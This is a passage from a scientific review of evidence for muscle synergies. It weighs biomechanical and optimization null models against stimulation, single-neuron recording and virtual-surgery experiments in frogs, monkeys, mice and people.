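As few as two principal components accounted for more than 80% of the variation among all these feasible patterns. *Biomechanical and Experimental Confounds to the Detection of Neurally-Generated Muscle Synergies*, a conference paper by Kutch, Kurse and colleagues that used the same method, reports three components. The calculation includes wasteful patterns as well as efficient ones, so the result does not depend on any strategy for choosing between them.

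Pushing in every direction doesn't draw out every combination of muscle activations. For example, if three muscles produce force in a plane, each force imposes two equations on the three activations, so the patterns that produce it form a line segment. Moving along the segment changes how hard the muscles pull against one another but not the net force. The segments for different directions are parallel, and together they form a tube. If the tube is long or flattened, two components describe most of it. The finger experiment also banned sideways force and twisting, which reduces the options further because those constraints apply whichever way the finger pushes.

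A larger force gives a wider tube, and forces of every size and direction together fill the whole space of activations. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas therefore propose an experiment in which people produce every force they can. If the EMG were still low-dimensional, they would attribute the reduction to the nervous system. They concede that the experiment might be too long or tiring. It would also leave an ambiguity, because a nervous system that picked the least effortful pattern for each force would leave much of the space empty even if it did not control muscles in groups.

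The limits on feasible force patterns explain less for the leg. The available algorithms couldn't list every feasible pattern for 44 muscles, so Kutch and Valero-Cuevas used a simplified leg with 14, which needed seven components to reach 80%. The finger's ratio of two components to seven muscles is close to what some synergy studies report, such as five synergies for 19 muscles in reaching. The leg's seven components for 14 muscles are a much smaller reduction than EMG studies find in walking. Feasibility alone can't explain the larger reduction in walking, but a rule for choosing among the feasible patterns might.

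### Least effort, muscle by muscle

The usual candidate for such a rule is least effort, with effort defined as the sum of the squared activations. Sharif Razavian, Mehrabi and McPhee (2015), in *A model-based approach to predict muscle synergies using optimization*, work out what it implies for muscles that turn one joint in the same direction. If muscle $i$ produces torque $h_i$ at full activation and the joint needs a torque $T$, the problem is

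$$\text{minimize}\ \sum_i a_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i h_i a_i=T$$

and the solution is

$$a_i=\frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j^2}\,T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{a_i}{a_j}=\frac{h_i}{h_j}$$

The ratio between two muscles' activations does not depend on the torque. For example, if three elbow flexors can produce up to 10, 5 and 2 newton-metres, the activations that produce 2.58 newton-metres with the least effort are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04. For twice the torque, they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.08. An observer would see the three muscles scale up and down together in the ratio 10 : 5 : 2, as if one command drove them all. The muscles share the load because effort is the sum of squared activations, so extra activation adds more effort in a muscle that is already more active. The ratios do change with the angle of the elbow, which alters each muscle's leverage.

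With several joints, the solution is similar as long as no muscle reaches its maximum:

$$a_i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k h_{ik}\lambda_k\Big)$$

Each joint torque that the task requires has its own number $\lambda_k$, and $h_{ik}$ is the torque that muscle $i$ can produce at joint $k$. As in the stretch rule, every muscle's activity is the positive part of a weighted sum of a few numbers that all the muscles share.

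De Groote, Jonkers and Duysens (2014), in *Task constraints and minimization of muscle effort*, tested the idea on walking. They recorded nine people walking at a comfortable speed and calculated the torque at each joint at every moment. Using a model with 43 separately controlled muscles per leg, they then calculated the muscle activations that would produce those torques with the least effort. When they factorized these activations, four people needed three synergies, four needed four and one needed five. Four synergies gave an average VAF of 94%.

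The groupings also resembled human ones. Clark and colleagues had earlier extracted synergies from the EMG of eight leg muscles in 20 other people. When De Groote and colleagues restricted their analysis to the same eight muscles, their synergies correlated with the matching ones from Clark and colleagues at 0.70 to 0.92. One of the synergies consisted mainly of calf muscles and was active late in the stance phase.

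The match was poorer for some individual muscles. The model missed strong activity in several thigh muscles at the end of the leg's swing, which De Groote and colleagues attribute partly to its lack of reflexes. A more basic limitation is that the model started from how people actually walk. If neural synergies shape a person's gait, they have already influenced the joint torques the model had to reproduce. The study therefore shows that least effort can explain how muscles share the work of a given walk, but not why people walk that way.

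The arm model of Steele and colleagues used the same cost function, and its synergies resembled people's almost as closely as people's resembled one another's. The clearest difference was in the rear part of the deltoid, which was grouped with the triceps in the model's synergies and with the rest of the deltoid in people's. In *Consequences of biomechanically constrained tasks* (2015), Steele and colleagues instead built synergies into a simulated controller and tested whether five factorization algorithms could recover them. With random commands and no task, some algorithms did well, with similarities above 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance. When a musculoskeletal model had to carry out a constrained task, similarity fell to between 0.3 and 0.4, partly because the task made the commands to different synergies rise and fall together. More variable commands reduced the problem but did not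 remove it.

### Synergies that fit the muscles and miss the target

Comparing muscle patterns alone gives little evidence of whether a controller could use them. In *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?*, De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2013) measured how altering the patterns affects task performance. Six men pushed with the wrist to move a cursor to 16 targets while electrodes recorded the electrical activity (EMG) of five muscles. The researchers fitted a pulling direction and strength to each muscle, then used the EMG instead of the actual wrist force to move the cursor. Because they had defined how muscle activity moved the cursor, they could calculate where any altered muscle pattern would have sent it.

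Four synergies reproduced the real EMG with a VAF of 95%, but the cursor would have missed the target by an average of 13.5% of the distance to it, compared with 3.6% for the original activity. A single synergy had a VAF of about 50% but didn't move the cursor, because it activated every muscle at its average level and the pulls cancelled out.

De Rugy and colleagues take these errors as a reason to doubt that synergies are control elements. This conclusion seems too strong, because factorization minimizes errors in muscle activity, whereas a controller that used synergies could adjust its commands to hit the target. Berger and d'Avella found that synergies can produce target forces as accurately as individual muscles, which suggests that such adjustment can work.

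Their null model is more damaging to the case for modules. They calculated the muscle activity that would take the least effort for each person's wrist, then factorized it in the same way as the real EMG. Changing the number of synergies had a similar effect on fit and aiming error in the calculated and real data, although with six people they could have missed a modest difference.

They also simulated 13 hypothetical muscles that pulled in directions spread evenly through space. When the task was to produce forces in a plane, four synergies were enough for a VAF above 90%. When the task was to produce forces in three dimensions, with the same muscles and the same rule, it took nine. The controller contained no synergies, so their number reflected the task. People may show a similar dependence. *The role of muscle synergies and task constraints* compared people with and without stroke and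 reported that less constrained tasks elicited a broader array of synergies.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

These effort calculations treat each moment separately and assume that muscles carry out commands exactly. But real commands are noisy, and sensory information arrives late. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan asked how the best possible controller would behave under those conditions. They presented the same theory to neuroscientists in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002).

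Todorov and Jordan started from the observation that people reach a goal reliably with movements that differ in detail each time. A controller that planned one trajectory and corrected every departure from it would suppress this variation. An optimal feedback controller follows what they call the minimal intervention principle, correcting a deviation only if it interferes with the task. Other corrections bring no benefit, take effort, and add noise, because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command.

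In one of their simulations, two separate masses start 20 cm apart on a line and have to stop at the same place, wherever that is. If both drift 2 cm to the right, they will still meet, so the controller does nothing. If only the left mass drifts 2 cm to the right, the gap has changed, and the controller adjusts the two masses in opposite directions. The corrections to the two motors are always equal and opposite, which would look to an observer like a synergy with weights of 1 and −1.

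Todorov and Jordan then changed the goal, so that the midpoint between the masses had to end at zero. The controller now had to correct shared drift but could ignore changes in the gap, so it sent both motors corrections in the same direction, and the apparent synergy became 1 and 1. No part of the controller grouped the motors in either task.

The general form of the control law shows where the coupling comes from:

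$$u^*=-Z^{-1}B^{T}v_x$$

The list $u^*$ contains the optimal commands, and $B$ describes how commands affect the body. $Z$ combines the penalty on effort with the extra noise that larger commands cause. The term $v_x$ is the slope of the cost-to-go, which is the total cost expected from the present state onward. If a deviation leaves the cost-to-go unchanged and its slope still zero, the controller issues no command. All the commands depend on this slope, so when a task penalizes deviations in only a few directions, many combinations of commands go unused. Experimenters commonly interpret those unused combinations as evidence of synergies.

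Whether people control movement this way is a separate, unsettled question. According to *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, a simulated arm with no sensory feedback can also vary more in task-irrelevant directions, if opposing muscles stiffen it suitably. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* reports active control of task-irrelevant variables too, which goes beyond minimal intervention.

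The minimal intervention principle also explained neural activity poorly in *Constraints on neural redundancy*. Subjects moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, so the experimenters knew exactly which differences in motor cortex activity had no effect on the cursor. Hypotheses based on minimal intervention and on minimal firing both failed to predict how this redundant activity was distributed, but the activity that did move the cursor predicted it well.

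These results are evidence against optimal feedback control as a complete theory of the nervous system. They matter less for its use as a null model, which requires only that a controller without modules can produce coordinated commands.

### The reply from human EMG

If the nervous system minimizes effort muscle by muscle, the calculation should predict how active each muscle is, as well as which muscles work together. Borzelli, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*, put this to the test. They analysed EMG from 17 arm and shoulder muscles in eight people, who pushed in 32 directions at a fifth of their maximum force. From the recordings they estimated a matrix $H$ that converts muscle activity into force, and extracted six or seven synergies, $W$. They then made two predictions for each target force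 $f$:

$$\text{least muscle effort:}\quad \min\|m\|^2\ \text{ such that }\ Hm=f$$

$$\text{least synergy effort:}\quad \min\|c\|^2\ \text{ such that }\ HWc=f$$

Minimizing effort over synergies predicted the recorded activity with an average R² of 0.65, compared with 0.02 for minimizing it over muscles, which was barely better than predicting the average pattern for every target. People tensed opposing muscles much more than the muscle-level calculation predicted. Borzelli and colleagues also tried 200 sets of random synergies for each person. These predicted the activity much less well than the real synergies, so the advantage did not come simply from having fewer commands.

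De Groote and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair. The synergies came from the same EMG that they then helped to predict, while the muscle-level calculation had no information about which muscles work together. With 17 muscles and six synergies, $W$ contains 102 numbers fitted to the recordings. The random synergies do not answer this objection, because shuffling the data destroyed the information that gave the real synergies their advantage. A fairer test would extract synergies from some force directions and use them to predict the others, or fit a separate effort penalty for each muscle in the muscle-level calculation.

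The objection to the comparison is convincing, but an R² of 0.02 is a poor muscle-level prediction whatever the alternative scored. It is also surprising because the arm model of Steele and colleagues used the same cost function in a similar task and produced human-like synergies. However, Steele and colleagues compared muscle groupings after factorization, while Borzelli and colleagues compared the activity of each muscle for each target. A model can group the right muscles and still get the amounts of activity wrong. Errors in the estimated $H$ may also have lowered the R².

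So people probably do not minimize squared activation in any simple way, at least in this task. Adding synergies does not always help either. Shuman and colleagues found that synergy constraints did not improve estimates of muscle activity during walking, in either unimpaired children or children with cerebral palsy. Their study is in the collection that Shourijeh, Mehrabi and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Advances in Musculoskeletal Modeling and Their Application to Neurorehabilitation*.

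### A fair comparison for a trained agent

Someone who infers modules from a trained policy's low-dimensional activity needs a similar comparison, with a controller that has the same body, task and reward but no modules. For a walking robot, this controller could be a trajectory optimizer, which adjusts the torque of every joint at every moment separately until the total reward stops improving. The analyst would then factorize the torques from the policy and the optimizer in the same way.

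The control needs to match the trained agent's body, task and cost function, because each can affect the patterns. Different bodies have different couplings between their joints. A different task can change the number of patterns, as it did from four to nine in the simulation by de Rugy and colleagues. The cost function selects among the feasible patterns, so an agent with a penalty on energy use will divide work among its motors differently from one without. An untrained network is a weaker control because, although it has no learned modules, it also can't perform the task.

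The comparison should be easier for simulated agents than for people, because a simulator's physics and reward are known exactly. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas doubted that anyone could yet build a model realistic enough to relate human EMG to changes in muscle length. Chai and Hayashibe's finding that the synergy level rises during training would be more informative if we also knew the level that an optimizer reaches with the same robot and reward. If the trained agent reached the same level as the optimizer, the rise would give little reason to believe in modules.

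If the optimizer has to reproduce the agent's own movements, as De Groote's model reproduced human walking, the comparison tests only how the motors share the work. It can't test whether the agent selected those movements from a stock of skills. Testing that would require letting the optimizer find its own way to earn the reward.

Even a perfect match would not show that modules are absent. Suppose low-dimensional activity is 95% likely in a controller with modules and 90% likely in one without. Observing it would then multiply the odds in favour of modules by only 95/90, or about 1.06. De Groote and colleagues acknowledge that the nervous system may organize real synergies so that they nearly minimize effort. Sharif Razavian and colleagues go further and suggest that evolution or learning has stored the results of optimization as synergies.

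*On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* distinguishes prescriptive synergies, which the nervous system imposes as a strategy, from descriptive synergies, which summarize the reduction in dimensions that any successful controller would show. Researchers still treat descriptive synergies as evidence of prescriptive ones. For example, *Generalizability of muscle synergies in isometric force generation versus point-to-point reaching* finds a small number of synergies in each of two tasks, with overlap between the tasks, and interprets both findings as support for a neural basis. One would also expect both findings if the same arm were controlled with a consistent cost function.

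Evidence is stronger when the rival controllers would behave differently. If the body changes so that an old muscle pattern becomes wasteful, an optimizer should abandon the pattern, while a controller with fixed synergies can only recombine them. De Rugy and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people faced altered simulated biomechanics and mostly scaled their old muscle patterns up or down instead of finding the new optimum. When the simulation mimicked a different arm posture, participants kept to patterns suited to their real posture. De Rugy and colleagues reason that re-optimizing the commands to a fixed set of synergies should have produced the patterns for the simulated posture. The behaviour therefore fits neither full optimization nor the flexible use of fixed synergies, and they suggest stored motor programs as another possibility.

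## Stimulating and recording the spinal cord and motor cortex

Experimenters can remove the influence of a task on muscle patterns by activating neurons directly with an electric current or light. The animal is usually under anaesthesia, or the experimenters have cut the connection between its brain and spinal cord, so it isn't trying to reach or support anything. If stimulating one small site still activates several muscles in steady proportions, the most likely explanation is the wiring between the site and the muscles, since neither least effort nor the demands of a task explains the grouping.

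It is harder to know how fully stimulation reveals an animal's repertoire. Electrodes reach a limited number of sites, and some circuits may not respond. Stimulation also makes many neurons fire at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur naturally, so an evoked pattern may not be one the animal uses.

### Force fields in the frog

Emilio Bizzi, Simon Giszter and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi did the founding experiments on frogs in the early 1990s. They separated the spinal cord from the brain and put an electrode into the lumbar cord, which controls the hindlimbs. They fixed the end of the leg in one position, stimulated a site in the cord, and measured the force the leg exerted. They then repeated the measurement with the leg in other positions, stimulating the same site each time. Together, the measured forces make up a force field, a map of how hard and in which direction the leg pushes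 from each position.

Alessandro and colleagues describe how the forces in each field converged on one point and kept their directions while their strength rose and fell. A free leg would move towards that point and stop there. Loeb and colleagues found in simulations that only a small subset of muscle combinations produced stable, convergent fields, and Bizzi and Cheung note that these combinations resembled the muscle groups that stimulation activated. Like the frog's locomotor synergies, the fields persisted without sensory signals from the leg, so reflexes do not seem to produce them.

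Different sites produced only a few kinds of field. The researchers then stimulated two sites, A and B, together. If the two circuits do not interfere with each other, the forces should add at every leg position $x$:

$$F_{AB}(x)\approx F_A(x)+F_B(x)$$

For example, if stimulating site A produces two newtons forwards and site B one newton sideways, stimulating both together should produce two newtons forwards and one sideways. According to Bizzi and Cheung, the measured field matched the sum in 83% of cases. This result led to the proposal that the spinal cord holds a few motor primitives, basic units of movement control, and that the brain makes larger movements by combining them.

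Summation is fairly weak evidence that each site controls a group of muscles. The forces of separate muscles add at the end of a limb that cannot move, so the forces would also add if each electrode drove a single muscle. Caggiano and colleagues came close to running this control in mice, using optogenetics, in which chosen neurons carry a light-sensitive protein and fire when light reaches them. The light activated motoneurons, which connect directly to muscle, in one strain and interneurons, which connect neurons to one another, in another. The forces added in 27 of 31 pairs of sites with motoneurons and 45 of 58 with interneurons. Summation therefore mainly shows that two sites can act at the same time without changing each other's effects much. The evidence that each site controls a group of muscles comes from the small number of fields and their convergence.

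### Silent sites and natural movements

An electric current also excites nerve fibres that are only passing the electrode. To avoid this, researchers applied tiny amounts of NMDA, a chemical that excites neurons, to the frog's cord. *Critical Points and Traveling Wave in Locomotion* reports that only 24% of the tested sites responded. Most of these produced a rhythm, while a minority produced a steady force in one of four directions. This more selective method also found a few directions, which is reassuring, but the sites that did not respond could hold patterns that NMDA did not bring out.

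There is better evidence that the evoked forces resemble natural ones. *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses* describes similar force patterns when a frog's spinal cord produces wiping movements, in which the leg brushes an irritant off the skin. Kargo and Giszter found that combinations of spinal force fields could also explain how frogs rapidly corrected a wipe.

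In the 15–20% of trials where the forces didn't add, one site's response replaced the other's. The same winner-take-all behaviour occurs naturally in turtles, along with blending of patterns, when their spinal cords generate swimming and scratching.

### The same test in monkeys

In 2020, Yaron, Kowalski and colleagues, in *Forelimb force direction and magnitude independently controlled by spinal modules*, repeated the frog experiment in the cervical cord of anaesthetized macaques, which controls the arm. They measured force at the wrist in seven positions and compared their results with earlier work:

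| Animal and preparation | Pairs of sites whose force directions matched the sum | Size of force relative to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Frog, cord separated from brain | 36 of 41 | 1.08 |
| Rat, cord separated from brain | 6 of 7 | Not specified |
| Cat, higher brain removed | 0 of 6 | 1.26 |
| Mouse, anaesthetized, interneurons | 45 of 58 | 0.84 to 1.37 across both strains |
| Monkey, anaesthetized | 23 of 30 | 2.65 |

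The cat is the exception, possibly because four of those six tests involved the opposite side of the cord. In monkeys, the directions added, but the forces were far larger than the sum predicted. The match in direction is also less impressive because a simpler rule does fairly well: the combined field just copies whichever single-site field is more similar to it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the sum scored 0.92 in monkeys and the single field scored 0.85. In frogs, the scores were 0.94 and 0.91.

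The synergy model describes muscle activity, so that activity should add as well. It did for the two muscles that best tracked the direction of force, one at the shoulder and one at the elbow, with a similarity of 0.91 against 0.29 by chance. For all 12 muscles, the similarity was only 0.44 against 0.23 by chance, and the wrist and finger muscles responded almost six times as strongly as the sum predicted. Yaron and colleagues conclude that spinal modules control the direction of force and that a source shared by the modules amplifies it. The data fit this for the shoulder and elbow, but simple addition describes the wrist and finger muscles poorly.

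### Neurons that act on several muscles

Unlike stimulation, recording single neurons doesn't force them to fire. The usual method is spike-triggered averaging. The analyst averages the stretches of a muscle's EMG that surround thousands of the neuron's spikes, so that unrelated activity cancels out. A narrow bump a few milliseconds after the spike suggests that the neuron excites that muscle's motoneurons. The muscles that show such effects make up the neuron's muscle field.

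Hart and Giszter applied the method to frogs in *A Neural Basis for Motor Primitives in the Spinal Cord* (2010). They found interneurons that affected several muscles and whose firing followed the activation of whole synergies better than the activity of single muscles. They concluded that sets of dedicated interneurons may organize individual primitives. *State‐dependent neural representations of muscle synergies in the spinal cord* (He, Salmas and colleagues, 2025) points out, however, that it is unclear whether a neuron whose muscle field matched a synergy also fired in time with that synergy, as a dedicated neuron should.

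### Motor cortex

In 2012, Overduin and others stimulated the motor cortex of macaques. The evoked muscle activity broke down into synergies that, according to Bizzi and Cheung, closely matched those from natural reaching and grasping. In *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* (2014), Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues acknowledged doubts about the method, which uses long, strong trains of pulses that may not imitate normal brain activity.

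*Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns* (Capaday, 2022) reports that 50- and 500-millisecond trains of stimulation activated the same muscles in anaesthetized cats, so the length of the train did not create the grouping. But cortical stimulation can also evoke patterns so varied that describing them would take roughly one synergy per muscle.

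Recordings from behaving monkeys also raise the question of whether the cortex stores synergies or computes muscle commands as needed. In *Representation of Muscle Synergies in the Primate Brain* (2015), Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues recorded muscles and cortical neurons while two macaques moved 25 objects of different shapes and sizes. They factorized the muscle and neural data separately, and the resulting synergies agreed in number, in timing and in how their size varied between objects. The researchers still describe storage as an open question. The same agreement would be expected if the cortex stored synergies or if it computed muscle commands as needed and its activity closely followed them.

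Evidence from stroke patients suggests that muscles are grouped at least partly below the cortex. Bizzi and Cheung report that after a stroke in motor cortical areas, people with mild to moderate impairment had similar synergies in both arms, even though one arm moved much worse. With more severe impairment, synergies in the affected arm tended to merge. The cortex may therefore select spinal groups and help keep them separate, even if it does not store them.

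### Interneurons and cortical cells for the hand

In a 2017 study, Takei and others looked for spinal modules that control the hand in macaques gripping a lever between finger and thumb. They recorded premotor interneurons, which connect directly to motoneurons. According to He and colleagues, the interneurons' muscle fields (the muscles each one influences) formed three clusters that matched the synergies in the EMG. The neurons' activity followed the timing of the synergies only roughly ($R^2$ = 0.61), and only after the researchers averaged neurons with similar muscle fields. *Synaptic and functional linkages between spinal premotor interneurons and hand-muscle activity* reports considerable mismatches between the muscles an interneuron excited and those whose activity it followed, and concludes that other structures must help to recruit the right muscles.

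One candidate is the corticomotoneuronal cell, a neuron in the motor cortex that connects directly to motoneurons. *Primate dexterous hand movements are controlled by functionally distinct premotoneuronal systems* (Takei, Oya and Seki, 2026) compared 14 spinal interneurons with 19 of these cortical cells during the same grip. The spinal interneurons excited 3.1 muscles on average, and the cortical cells excited 1.8. The study estimated that a spinal interneuron supplied about 1% of the activity in each muscle it excited, four times as much as a cortical cell.

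Takei and colleagues then split the EMG into the part that synergies reproduced, about 90% of the variance, and the remainder. The spinal neurons' firing had an average correlation of 0.73 with the matching synergy and −0.04 with the remainder. For cortical cells, the averages were 0.25 and zero. They conclude that the spinal neurons provide coarse, synergistic control and the cortical cells fine-tune individual muscles.

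The spinal half of this conclusion has more support than the cortical half. Some cortical cells followed the remainder closely, but the average correlation was zero, which doesn't show that cortical cells generate it. But all the spinal data came from one monkey whose recordings the 2017 study had already used, so the agreement between the two studies is not an independent replication. An earlier comparison during wrist movements found the opposite difference in muscle fields, with spinal neurons acting on fewer muscles than cortical cells. Takei and colleagues suggest that gripping and wrist movements may use different strategies.

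### Stable synergies and changeable neurons

If dedicated interneurons store synergies, each neuron should keep its muscle field when activity elsewhere in the cord changes. To test this, He and colleagues shone a laser on the exposed spinal cords of nine anaesthetized mice, moving it in steps of 0.2 millimetres, while recording six hindlimb muscles and one or two neurons per animal. They used a single beam just strong enough to move a muscle, a stronger beam, or two weak beams at different places.

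The set of synergies barely changed, and 90% of them had a consistent match in the other condition. A neuron's muscle field was consistent between two conditions in only four of 14 comparisons. Under the stronger beam, the synergy that best matched the neuron was usually a mixture of its old match and another synergy. With two beams, it was almost always an entirely different synergy.

He and colleagues suggest that neurons further upstream select and combine synergies according to the state of the cord, while premotor interneurons keep the synergies themselves stable. This is plausible, but they did not record from those interneurons. The effects in the EMG were broad and often began before the recorded neuron fired, so other neurons active at the same time must have contributed. A neuron's apparent muscle field could therefore change depending on which other neurons were active, even if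 its own connections stayed the same.

The contrast between stable synergies and changeable neurons may also come partly from the way they were compared. The researchers could pair synergies across conditions by best match, but had to compare each neuron with itself. The neurons' muscle fields had an average similarity of 0.83 to their best-matching synergies, but with only six muscles and three or four synergies, chance alone would produce fairly high matches. There were also only 13 neurons, and their firing rates did not follow the activation of their preferred synergies.

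### Jumping mice

Nicola, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A spinal substrate for modular control of natural behavior*, studied mice jumping across a gap. Before take-off, the muscles that straighten the hip, knee and ankle fire in a burst together. Muscles that bend the hip and ankle then fire in a second burst before flight, when all three joints bend. When the researchers widened the gap from 10 to 20 centimetres, the straightening burst grew but the bending burst did not. A controller with one adjustable command for each burst could produce this pattern, but so could an optimizer, since a longer jump needs more force at take-off.

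To test whether the movements need the spinal cord or just follow from momentum and gravity, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the lumbar cord. Each pulse of light stopped activity in muscles across the leg while it lasted. A pulse during propulsion kept the mice from completing the jump. A pulse during flight disturbed the hip and ankle, but the knee moved normally, presumably because passive forces were enough to bend it. The experiment shows that both phases need spinal activity, but not that they use separate circuits, because the light suppressed the muscles of both.

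The researchers next looked for neurons that had been active during jumping, then used light to activate six genetically defined classes of interneuron in resting mice. Four classes produced only limited or variable movements. Activating V3 neurons straightened the hip, knee and ankle, as in the propulsion phase of a jump. Activating dILB6 neurons, an excitatory class, bent all three joints, as in the flight phase.

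They then gave 50-millisecond pulses during jumps. Activating V3 neurons had no detectable effect on the joints during propulsion or flight. Activating dILB6 neurons during propulsion reduced the extension of the hip and ankle, and activating them during flight bent the hip, knee and ankle further. So dILB6 neurons could produce or strengthen flexion at rest, during propulsion and in flight.

### Flexible control within a muscle

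The synergy model gives each muscle a single level of activation, but a muscle contains many motor units, each consisting of one motoneuron and the fibres it drives. According to the standard account, all the motoneurons of a muscle receive a common command, and small units join in before large ones as the command grows. In that case, the firing rate of unit $i$ is

$$r_i(t)=f_i\big(x(t+\tau_i)\big)$$

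where $x$ is the shared command, $\tau_i$ allows for a small difference in timing, and $f_i$ never falls as $x$ rises. One unit's rate therefore can't rise while another's falls, apart from small timing differences. If two units each fire ten times a second at one moment, the same command can't later drive them at twenty and five.

Marshall, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible neural control of motor units*, found many such violations in a macaque. The monkey pushed against a force sensor to steer an icon along a path of dots, while electrodes recorded up to 21 units in an arm, shoulder or chest muscle. In one triceps recording, three of seven units were inactive while force rose slowly over four seconds, but strongly active when the force oscillated three times a second. In sessions with varied forces, the researchers had to discard on average 6.4 of 9.6 units before the rest were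 consistent with a single command. Changing the length of the shoulder muscle also changed which units were active.

This flexibility may be useful because large units usually produce shorter twitches, which can help force fall quickly between peaks. Marshall and colleagues simulated a muscle whose units could be recruited freely to match each target force as accurately as possible. The simulated muscle used small units first for slow changes and relied more on large ones for fast oscillations, much as the monkey's did.

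Stimulating the cortex showed one way the brain could exert this control. Two electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart activated different units in the same chest muscle, and in 13 of 18 sessions the balance between units depended on which electrode delivered the current. These results come from one monkey, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a muscle's units do not always share one command.

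The finding doesn't rule out groups that span several muscles, since a spinal interneuron could still excite parts of many muscles while the cortex adjusts individual motor units. But it undermines the simple count in which four synergies replace fourteen muscle commands, because the nervous system may control more than fourteen things. Ordinary EMG hides these extra dimensions because it blends a muscle's motor units into one signal.

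Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025), in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, report similar flexibility in the cortex itself. Their macaques controlled a single external degree of freedom, yet activity in the primary motor cortex moved among many dimensions and reflected several distinct computations. High dimensionality does not exclude modules, or "subskills" as the title calls them, since a controller could have many and use only a few at a time.

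### A model short of physiology

In a 2021 review, Cheung and Seki argued that both the synergy model and the algorithms that extract synergies are not grounded enough in neurophysiology. The criticism is notable because both have published evidence for neural synergies. They recommended building findings from stimulation and recording into the model, instead of using those experiments only to confirm what factorization has found.

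Several results suggest how the synergy model might need to change. The model adds synergies linearly, but the monkey's hand muscles responded almost six times as strongly as the sum. Non-negative factorization forbids negative weights, but inhibitory interneurons can reduce a muscle's activity. The model also treats each muscle as one unit, but Marshall and colleagues found that it isn't. A synergy from factorization may therefore correspond only approximately to a real spinal group, and a poor match between a neuron and a synergy may result from errors in the extracted synergy.

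### What one cell type can support

The dILB6 experiment identifies a specific candidate for a spinal module, a class of cells that can bend three joints in three situations. The demands of jumping alone can't explain this flexion, because stimulation also produced it at rest and even when it worked against the push-off.

It is less certain that mice normally use these neurons to bend the leg in flight. Many dILB6 neurons were active during jumps, which suggests they take part, but Nicola and colleagues only activated the neurons and never silenced them, so jumps might proceed normally without them. The light also activated all the labelled neurons at once. If some bend the hip and others the knee or ankle, activating them together would look like a single three-joint module. This is plausible because dILB6 corresponds to two cell types in an atlas of the mouse spinal cord.

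The evoked flexion resembles the reflex that pulls a paw away from something painful, so jumping and withdrawal may share these neurons. If silencing them weakened flexion in both behaviours but left extension normal, that would be good evidence of reuse.

Even then, the result would establish only one module, and a general modular scheme needs many. The other candidate from the same screen, V3, straightened the leg at rest but had no detectable effect during a jump. Nicola and colleagues think it probably amplifies the activity of extensor muscles, which it could do without holding a movement pattern. The mouse evidence makes it more likely that some spinal circuits work as modules, but it shows little about how much of an animal's movement they account for.

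## Relearning after the link between muscles and movement is changed

Researchers can change what each muscle does to the limb instead of stimulating the nervous system. If a controller can only mix a few fixed synergies, it should adapt easily when a new mixture can compensate for the change, and slowly when compensating requires muscle patterns that no mixture can produce.

### Virtual surgery

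Denise Berger, Andrea d'Avella and others tested this prediction in 2013 with a method they called virtual surgery. As in the wrist experiment by de Rugy and colleagues, a participant pushes without moving the arm, and a computer uses the EMG and an estimate of each muscle's pull to move a cursor. The computer then changes the directions of the estimated pulls, as if a surgeon had reattached the tendons.

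In the linear synergy model, muscle activity is $m = Wc$. If each column of $H$ gives the pull of one muscle, the force on the cursor is

$$f = Hm = HWc$$

Each column of $HW$ is then the pull of one synergy. After a compatible surgery, the synergies can still combine to push in any direction. After an incompatible surgery, they all pull along a single line, although the muscles can still combine to push in any direction if controlled independently.

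Take six hypothetical muscles and three synergies, AB, CD and EF, each of which activates its two muscles equally. The table gives each pull as a rightward and an upward force:

| | Before surgery | Compatible surgery | Incompatible surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Muscle B | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Muscle C | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Muscle D | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
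| Muscle E | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Muscle F | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Synergy AB | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Synergy CD | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Synergy EF | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) |

Before surgery, commands of 0.5 to AB and 1 to CD push the cursor straight up with a force of 2. After the compatible surgery, the same commands push it straight down, but the controller can push it up again just by sending CD's command to EF instead. After the incompatible surgery, the old commands produce no net force, and no other mixture of the three synergies can push the cursor up or down. Muscle C could do it alone, but this controller can't activate C without D.

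The incompatible surgery moves only two tendons, while the compatible one moves four. A controller that sets every muscle separately has the same six pulls available in both cases, so there is no obvious reason why the incompatible surgery should be harder for it. Berger's team also matched the surgeries in their experiment for difficulty, using the average change in muscle activity each required.

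### Slower learning and new muscle patterns

The 2013 experiment had eight participants, according to *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* (Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026). The initial direction error fell more slowly after incompatible surgeries than after compatible ones. The original synergies also became worse at reproducing people's muscle activity, more so under incompatible surgeries. UBC Sensorimotor Systems Lab's *Synergies and Modularity in Human Sensorimotor Control* (2013) presents the result as direct evidence that synergies are key elements of a modular architecture.

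The loss of fit complicates that conclusion a little, because it means that people began to produce muscle patterns outside their old synergies within a single session, even though these patterns did not yet bring the cursor to the target reliably. In a later experiment, participants had more time on each trial and improved after incompatible surgeries too. Berger and d'Avella (2024), in *Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke*, conclude that synergies are not hard-wired and that people can learn new ones with enough practice. Some of the changes in muscle patterns lasted after cursor control returned to normal.

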